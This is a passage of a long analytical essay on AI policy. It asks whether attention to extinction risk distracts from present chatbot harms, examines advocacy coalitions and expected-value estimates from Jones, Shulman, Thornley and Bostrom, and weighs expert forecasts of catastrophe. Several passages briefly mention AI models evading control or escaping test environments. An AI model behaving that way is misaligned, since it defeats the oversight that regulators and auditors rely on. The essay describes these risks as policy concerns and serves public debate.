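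Their best example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The same exercise can catch toxic outputs and show how easily someone could manipulate the model or extract dangerous information from it. Their wider argument, that there is little reason to think work on one kind of risk will impede work on the other, is a prediction about politics. They give reasons for it but no data, so they have not tested the claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms.

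Present harms may help to get the larger dangers discussed. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, says in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that concern about children made safety part of a conversation that had been about beating China. Weiss compares AI products to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before children use them. His organisation lobbied for a Californian bill whose original version would have required AI companies to have their products audited for safety.

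Whether the two causes really help each other depends on the remedy:

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can reveal that a chatbot encourages self-harm | Can reveal that a model helps with weapons or evades control |
| Incident reports | Record injuries to users | Record warning signs, such as an escape from a test environment |
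| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff expose unsafe products | Lets staff expose dangers in unreleased models |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for injuries | Encourages care, but no company could pay for a true catastrophe |
| Age checks | Keep children away from unsuitable chatbots | None |
| Limits on training | Little, since the products are already on sale | Could delay or prevent a more dangerous model |

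Campaigners will not give up the measures that serve only their own cause. Weiss calls age assurance the "linchpin" of most regulation for children, but it would do nothing about a swarm of hijacked computers. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction claim, concede that supporters of the two causes can also favor different technical work. Someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove bias and toxic language from their training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider ineffective.

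Even the measures that both causes share, such as audits, overlap less than they seem to. An auditor who spends a week checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns very little about whether the underlying model would break out of a test environment. The two checks need different tests and probably different specialists. The causes can share the legal power to demand an audit, the office that receives reports, and the protection for employees who speak up. This saves a legislature from creating each of these twice, but the office still has a fixed budget, and its director has to decide which inspectors to hire. The competition that Hanna and Bender fear could reappear in those hiring decisions after the law has passed.

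### An experiment on 10,800 people

The distraction claim is partly psychological, and that part can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with hypotheses registered in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

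Participants each read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

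Headlines about existential threats raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The corresponding rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could easily be due to chance. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms well above existential ones on both capability and likelihood, whatever they had read.

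One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses, the P value (the probability of a result at least this strong by luck alone) was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third experiment, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.11, and the published P value implies that the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in the second rated only one of each type. A small effect is still possible, as is a difference between the British and American participants.

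Together, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about deepfakes or bias. But they can't show what happens in a legislature, so the title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is broader than their evidence. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. Reading five headlines is also very different from spending years among lobbyists, advisers and donors who care mostly about one kind of risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result weighs against a simple distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

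### Budgets and legislatures

The nearest thing to a test on institutions came in 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement made existential risk front-page news within about two months. If attention were zero-sum, work on present harms should have suffered, but Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

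These figures are reassuring, but they cover only the first months, and foundations can take a year or more to change what they fund. They also don't show what the same groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so it's reasonable to check whether the paper's examples were chosen to suit its argument.

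Swoboda and colleagues give political examples that support different answers. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues treat the veto as evidence against distraction, but a failed bill also takes up hearing and staff time. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reasonably reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global problems, although deepfake fraud also crosses borders.

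More recent law-making offers little support for the claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms. Twenty-nine states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) identifies chatbots, children and high-risk uses as the states' main concerns. Connecticut put rules on frontier developers, chatbots and youth safety into one act. Attention to catastrophe has not kept present harms off the agenda, though the states might have done even more for children without it.

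The advocates have also begun to cooperate. In a letter dated 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals asked Senate leaders for binding federal rules on advanced AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Common Sense Media, the youth group Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies, alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

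The joint letter's "minimum threshold" consists of safety standards set by government, independent evaluations of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Extra safety requirements for children's chatbots come near the end, among "other important measures". Hanna and Bender could reasonably cite that order as an example of what they fear. But the freedom for states to go further would also help the child-safety groups, because states could keep passing their own chatbot laws and Common Sense Media could still campaign for age checks elsewhere. The letter shows that the two camps can agree on a programme, though it doesn't show that either will get a law sooner.

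### Using one harm to sell a different rule

The opposite worry is that campaigners may use present harms to win support for rules whose real purpose is something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings give a campaigner who privately cares most about extinction a reason to talk about children instead.

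Opponents made this accusation about a Utah bill, HB 286, in early 2026. *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, called the bill's child-safety language "window dressing" for rules on frontier developers and alleged that donors from the effective altruism movement were behind the campaign. The charge of concealment is weak, because the bill's announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (Utah Policy), named the most severe risks from advanced AI in its first sentence and children in its second. The bill itself, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), also defined catastrophic risk and child-safety risk separately and required a separate plan for each.

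A better criticism is that the bill's child-safety provisions were real but poorly targeted, perhaps because its drafters had started with catastrophic risk. The bill applied only to developers with very large models and at least $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold makes sense for catastrophic risk, but it would probably have missed Character.AI, the much smaller service that Sewell Setzer used.

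Joining the two causes in one bill may also have reduced support for its child-safety provisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader the bill was "unfixable". It then stalled. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, quotes the speaker of the Utah House sympathising with the administration because the bill touched on national security, an objection nobody raises to a rule about suicidal teenagers. The speaker promised to move ahead with a separate bill on companion chatbots. That bill passed the House by 68 votes to 1, but Ungovr records that it never cleared the Senate, so separating the causes did not guarantee success either.

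People can honestly support the same policy for different reasons, as Stix and Maas recommend. But a coalition misleads its members or the public if they would withdraw their support on learning what the rule does or who is paying for the campaign.

By that test, the clearest failure in 2026 involved a company and had nothing to do with extinction. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays a report that people involved in California's Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had not known that OpenAI was funding it. According to Futurism's *Open Secrets*, lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the group and then asked children's organisations around the country to endorse its proposals. OpenAI's interest in the subject was already public, because in January it and Common Sense Media (2026) had announced their support for a ballot measure on children and AI. But the organisations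 that lent their names to the coalition say nobody told them who ran it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child-safety advocates in objecting that the ballot measure would protect OpenAI by limiting families' ability to sue.

A campaign can disclose its donors and still offer the wrong evidence. ParentsRISE!, a group of parents whose children died after online harms, urged Utah's leaders to pass the combined bill because "the risks posed by AI are not hypothetical". That is true of the chatbot half, but the other half dealt with disasters that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, and those are still hypothetical. The parents made a stronger argument in the same letter. They had watched a powerful industry dismiss concerns because it expected nobody to hold it responsible, and they saw AI companies starting to do the same. A legislator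 can accept that as a reason to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers for both kinds of risk.

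## What does counting expected lives show?

Present harms may help a bill win votes, but they aren't evidence that a law against catastrophe would save anyone. The argument for speed relies instead on its third claim, that acting against the catastrophe can be expected to save many lives. Some economists and philosophers have estimated how many, and their estimates are far larger than any count of demonstrated harms.

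### An example with 330 million people

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 330 million Americans within the next 20 years. That is 3.3 million expected deaths, or 165,000 a year. A rule that cut the risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, would save 16,500 expected lives a year. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a figure of about 41,000 American road deaths a year, so this rule would do about as much good as preventing two in every five of those deaths.

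If the chance is instead one in a million, the risk comes to 16.5 expected deaths a year, and the same rule would prevent fewer than two of them.

In the example, 165,000 deaths a year is an average, spread over 20 years, of a 99% chance that AI kills no one and a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Nobody expects 165,000 people to die in any particular year. Road deaths, by contrast, happen every year, and officials can count them before and after they lower a speed limit.

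The answer depends on two inputs, the probability of the catastrophe and the effect of the rule:

| Chance of catastrophe over 20 years | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year if a rule removes a tenth of the risk | Lives saved a year if it removes a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650,000 | 165,000 | 1,650 |
| 1% | 165,000 | 16,500 | 165 |
| 0.1% | 16,500 | 1,650 | 16.5 |
| One in a million | 16.5 | 1.65 | 0.0165 |

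The number of lives saved in each column falls by a factor of 100,000 from the top row to the bottom, although the population and the catastrophe stay the same. Nobody has measured either the probability of the catastrophe or the rule's effect on it. People argue a great deal about the probability, including whether anyone can defend a figure like 1%. The rule's effect gets less attention, though it matters just as much. The "tenth" in the example is invented. A rule that drove development towards more careless companies might instead raise the risk by a tenth and cause 16,500 additional expected deaths a year.

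The 16,500 expected lives and the deaths in the chatbot lawsuits are different kinds of number. The families suing OpenAI can name the person who died and produce a transcript. Even if the AI rule worked perfectly, nobody could ever identify anyone it had saved. That doesn't make expected lives fictitious, since seat-belt laws also save people nobody can name. But the case for the AI rule rests on two guesses, whereas the case for seat belts is based on many thousands of crashes.

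### Putting a price on the risk

Governments weigh expected lives against costs using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in the United States. This figure summarizes what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain that economists estimate such sums by asking people directly or by observing their choices, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of roughly $7 million to $16.5 million.

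At $10 million a life, the rule in the example is worth $165 billion a year if the risk is 1% and $16.5 million a year if the risk is one in a million. The smaller amount might cover the cost of the office that enforces the rule.

### How much would a rational society spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used the same value of life to work out a budget. He imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. This person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar spent there does as much good as the last dollar spent on living well. At that point:

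s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. *Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it plausibly at least 0.01. He takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the *risk* over two decades. He measures the *value of life* in years of consumption: $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year is about 180. So:

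0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year) on reducing the risk. He reaches this result by counting only the interests of people alive today.

He then builds a fuller model in which spending becomes less effective as it grows. In its baseline case, the danger lasts ten years, the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

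Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk is 0.1% rather than 1%, the best level falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. A government that doesn't know which case it is in needs the policy that does best across all of them. That policy may differ from the average of the best policies for each case, so the 8.1% figure isn't a recommendation.

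The very large percentages are also inconsistent with Jones's own numbers. He calculates that removing all the removable risk in the baseline case would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the reduction is worth by his own valuation. The likely cause is that the model in his March 2025 draft counts the cost of ten years of spending as though it were one year's.

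The short formula needs the same correction. In dollars, 0.01 × 1% × $10 million comes to $1,000 for each American, or $330 billion for the country, to cover the whole period of danger. Spread over ten years, that is $33 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP rather than 1.8%. In the baseline case, the best spending after the correction would be zero, because even the first dollar spent on safety would bring benefits worth only about 42 cents.

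This weakens Jones's conclusion less than it may seem to. His baseline assumes that spending a whole year of American output would only lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is extremely pessimistic. If the first few billion dollars of safety research reduce risk even three times as much per dollar, they are worth spending. So Jones may well be right that society should spend much more than it does, but his figures of 8% and 16% are too unreliable to cite as evidence.

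The paper has since become a chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), in a University of Chicago Press book, and the chapter's abstract repeats the main conclusions. In January 2026 Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). He added that nobody has to believe in a 90% chance of disaster to want action, because a 1% chance already justifies economically large measures.

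Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19 that needs no model. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through lockdowns and people's own caution, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might seem reasonable. The comparison shows that societies will give up a lot of income to avoid deaths. But the virus was already filling hospitals, and people knew that staying at home would slow its spread. AI catastrophe is not a demonstrated harm, and there is no remedy for it that people have similar reason to trust. Jones also says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

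### A budget is not a law

Jones's model addresses how much to spend but leaves open what to spend it on. He ends his paper by asking which policies are called for, and mentions a tax on AI chips to fund safety research as one possibility. An advocate who cites him in support of a particular bill still needs separate arguments for that bill.

A failed research grant wastes money, but a failed law can also raise the risk or hold back useful products, and it is much harder to cancel. Most of a law's costs fall on companies and their customers, so they don't appear in government budgets. The law helps only if it covers the dangerous systems, developers obey it, and their obedience prevents the disaster. Jones's "effectiveness" combines these conditions into a single number, which may be high for one rule and zero or negative for another.

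Someone might defend three different measures by pointing to the same 1% risk. A programme of safety research would cost what Congress decides to spend. A duty to report incidents would cost very little, but it prevents nothing until somebody reads the reports and acts on them. A ban on training stronger models might lower the risk a great deal, but it would also prevent whatever those models would have done for medicine and the economy. A legislator can't choose between these measures by looking at the size of the risk alone.

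### Leaving future generations out

Many people associate this kind of arithmetic with longtermism, the view that making humanity's distant future go well is especially important. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so a longtermist can argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think that democratic governments can't act on that argument, because many voters reject its premise and it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They count very cautious regulation of technology among those sacrifices, since it might deprive people of cures.

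They argue that governments don't need it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind officials already apply to roads and pollution, justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes even if future people count for nothing. Their calculation for the United States covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together:

1. A set of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade.
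2. It would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and officials discount it by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion today.

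The measures therefore pass the test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley choose cautious figures for the value of life and the discount rate, which makes the result more robust. The result depends mostly on the second step. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like this one, differing only in the things we are unsure of. They find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. If the true figure were below about 0.6 in a thousand, the measures would fail the test.

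This calculation supports AI regulation less than it first appears to. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, which Shulman and Thornley can also justify by the known frequency of pandemics like Covid-19. They allow up to $10 billion for AI, to be spent on safety and governance research. The calculation doesn't include any rules that would bind AI companies.

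Still, by the same method, spending $10 billion on AI safety is justified if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000. But no one can tell a programme that lowers the risk by that much from one that does nothing.

### Pascal's mugging

James Broughel, an economist at the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects to this whole style of reasoning in *Rules for Robots*, calling it "Pascal's mugging" after a story by Nick Bostrom. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fabulous reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until, even multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal gives it, it is worth more than the wallet. Pascal then hands the wallet over. Broughel thinks people reason the same way about extinction when they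 argue that any sacrifice is justified to reduce even the remotest chance of it. He wants them to show empirically that the problem exists, and then prove that their solution would work.

A 1% chance is not remote in this sense. Homeowners insure against fires less likely than that, and no airline would keep flying a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Calling the argument a Pascal's mugging doesn't answer someone who offers good grounds for the 1% estimate.

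The trick also needs a reward that can grow without limit, and counting only living people sets a limit. At $10 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is therefore worth $3.3 billion, which a rich country could easily afford. Broughel's objection does apply to longtermists who add trillions of possible descendants, which gives Shulman and Thornley another reason to leave those descendants out.

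Broughel's first demand is too strict for a danger that may strike only once. If "empirically" means that a catastrophe must already have happened, nobody could act in time to prevent the first one. He accepts that waiting for problems to emerge may not work for existential risks, although he presumes that there would be early signs. He also accepts strict rules where a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

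His second demand is harder to meet. Even if the risk is 1%, the chance that a particular clause in a bill prevents disaster may be one in a million or less, and the clause's supporters rarely explain why they think the chance is higher. It is reasonable to ask them for a plausible account, though not proof, of how the clause would prevent the disaster.

### The lives that delay could cost

Broughel also points out that caution can cause deaths. Golden rice is genetically engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and by some estimates he cites, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. If advanced AI would bring new medicines, a law that slows AI down could cause deaths by delaying them, and a count of expected lives has to include those deaths.

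Bostrom (2026) makes the most extreme version of this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which surprised people who knew him for his warnings about AI. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others make. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

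His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine will keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy as long as:

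(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such a risk, and he adds several complications before drawing any practical lesson. But the limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%. If it had just a 1% chance of delivering the 1,400 years and a 99% chance of leaving lifespans as they are, launching would still increase expected years of life at a 25% risk of killing everyone. As in Pascal's mugging, a small chance of a huge outcome determines the result, but here the outcome is a speculative cure instead of a speculative disaster.

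The more useful model asks how long to wait. Each year of delay costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes, while safety research makes the eventual launch less dangerous. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (0.025) and m₁ (about 0.0007). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50%, about eight months for 20%, and zero for 5%. With a starting risk of 1%, waiting makes sense only if research can remove more than 90% of it within a year.

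This is a problem for anyone who uses a 1% risk to argue for slowing AI down. One per cent of the world's eight billion people is 80 million, and at 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 15 months. If superintelligence would stop nearly all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a 15-month delay would lead to about as many deaths as completely removing the 1% risk would prevent.

However, no AI system has ended ageing or come close to it, so the lives lost to delay are at least as speculative as the lives lost to catastrophe. A sceptic who dismisses the 1% as guesswork can't consistently count 170,000 deaths a day as a harm of regulation. Even a cure that AI discovered tomorrow would take time to reach most patients. Bostrom himself says that medical discoveries by AI systems just short of superintelligence would need clinical trials and years of wider distribution.

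Some of his other refinements favour a later launch, and others an earlier one. If people care less about the distant future, the extra centuries lose much of their value and it is usually better to wait longer. People who value each added year less than the one before, and so would refuse a coin toss between death and a doubled lifespan, should also be more cautious. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best launch date is earlier. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence could justify a long postponement, since most people would live to see the later and safer launch.

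Earlier models gave similar results. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found it worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. In a 2024 paper, summarised in his later one, Jones supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The risk worth taking then depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Someone who is already rich gains little from more wealth and could lose their life, so caution is usually best for them. But if AI also lowers death rates, people are risking their lives for the chance of longer ones, and Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking.

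Several assumptions can therefore change whether a delay saves lives or costs them:

| Assumption | Delay tends to save lives if | Delay tends to cost lives if |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | It is tens of per cent | It is around 1% |
| Safety work during the delay | It reduces the risk faster than people die of other causes | Little gets done, or development moves to careless places |
| Medical benefit | AI adds little to lifespans, or cures arrive without superintelligence | AI soon prevents most deaths from age and disease |
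| Whose lives count | Future generations count as well | Only people alive today count |
| Reach of the rule | It holds back only the dangerous systems | It holds back medical AI too |

Bostrom's critics have concentrated on whose lives count. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely, but his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately considers only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that this leaves out what most existing people want, including a future for those who come after them. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should take such a risk without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A commenter on the paper's online version added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should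 have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality.

Bostrom replied there that he doesn't regard the narrow view as the whole of ethics, but that working out what it implies is still useful. Another commenter defended him by arguing that voters and families spend far more on the living than on distant descendants. That is true, but people can put the living first and still think it terrible for humanity to end, so the narrow view is a poor description of what they want. Häggström's point about consent doesn't depend on the numbers. In Bostrom's own comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, however good the surgeon's statistics are.

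The dispute doesn't apply to most AI rules, because they would hardly delay anything. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers, for example, doesn't delay a cancer drug. But the lives lost to delay matter a great deal when someone proposes a moratorium or a slow licensing system.

### What would a year's wait cost?

None of these calculations settles how quickly lawmakers should act. The 1% risk in the first example yields 3.3 million expected deaths over 20 years, and a rule that removes a tenth of it saves 330,000 lives in all. What a legislature loses by passing that rule a year late depends on when the danger falls:

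- If the danger is spread evenly over the 20 years, a year's wait costs 16,500 expected lives.
- If all of it falls in the next two years, the same wait costs 165,000.
- If none of it falls in the first five years, the wait costs nothing, provided that the rule is in force by then.

The total is 330,000 in every case, so no one can tell from it which case is real. A risk's urgency has to be established separately from its size.

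It is similarly uncertain when a pause in AI development would do the most good. Bostrom expects this to be late, once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can test it before releasing it widely. He advises reaching that point quickly and then slowing down. He warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model of a period of rapid AI progress, a month's pause is worth most at the start, and from about the sixteenth month it does more harm than good. By then the existing AI system is already dangerous, so a pause leaves people exposed to it while research can prevent little further danger. According to the paper, later pauses could be worth more if stronger AI systems make safety research much more productive,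 as Bostrom expects.

Waiting can also improve the rule. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over 20 years, and a year of study would let lawmakers write a rule that removes an eighth of the risk instead of a tenth. The better rule would cover only 19 of those years, but it would save about 392,000 expected lives, compared with 330,000 for the rule they could pass today.

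## Can anyone say how likely a catastrophe is, and what if not?

Every calculation of expected lives depends on a probability, and so far those probabilities have been assumptions. If nobody can show that 1% is a better estimate than 50%, the same calculation will support almost any policy.

### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that lawmakers should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a probability that they think nobody can justify. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them privately.

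Forecasters usually justify a probability by pointing to similar cases. A car insurer, for example, looks up the accident records of comparable drivers. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

A tested theory can help researchers estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that no one has observed. No one has seen an asteroid wreck civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The unknowns about AI are how the technology will progress and how people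 will govern it, and no comparable theory covers those.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an AI expert near the top of the range gave a probability at least 100 times that of a superforecaster near the bottom.

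They also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer. Some suggested that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

### Newer forecasts

Those figures are now four years old. Experts have since answered questions about catastrophe in two larger exercises, and at first sight the results are very inconsistent.

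Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The panel estimated that, if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which the experts rated among the most severe risks.

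The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progressed so rapidly that it could match the best humans at mental and physical work, and a 0.08% chance if progress was slow.

The two panels defined catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion, as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The botnet that Amodei fears would meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one.

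| Who was asked | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
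| Expert panel, mid-2026 | A tenth of humanity dead, by 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | A tenth of humanity dead, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Anyone who quotes "the chance of catastrophe" without giving the definition and the date can therefore choose from a very wide range of estimates. The 2026 panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and its superforecasters gave 70%.

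Four years of fast progress don't seem to have raised the long-range estimates. In 2022 the median AI expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, slightly above the 2026 panel's estimate under rapid progress. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members. The 2026 survey also closed six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

Who answers affects the result as much as when. The 2023 figures come from a survey that went to about 20,000 AI researchers, of whom 2,778 took part and 1,321 answered this particular question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of them took a doomer's point of view, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. At the other extreme, an audience that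 had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of about 50% before the speakers began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). (The personal estimates of company chiefs have a further problem, since those people are also selling AI.)

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years between a question about automating all labour and one about AI that could do most professions as well as a typical human. The questions do differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that large.

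AI models can't settle the matter either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question the human researchers had answered. Nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the 0% to 70% given by nine-tenths of the researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have already written. Treating the models as separate experts would therefore mostly count the same human guesses again.

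### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

For most kinds of forecast, people can trust whoever has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this fails for very rare events.

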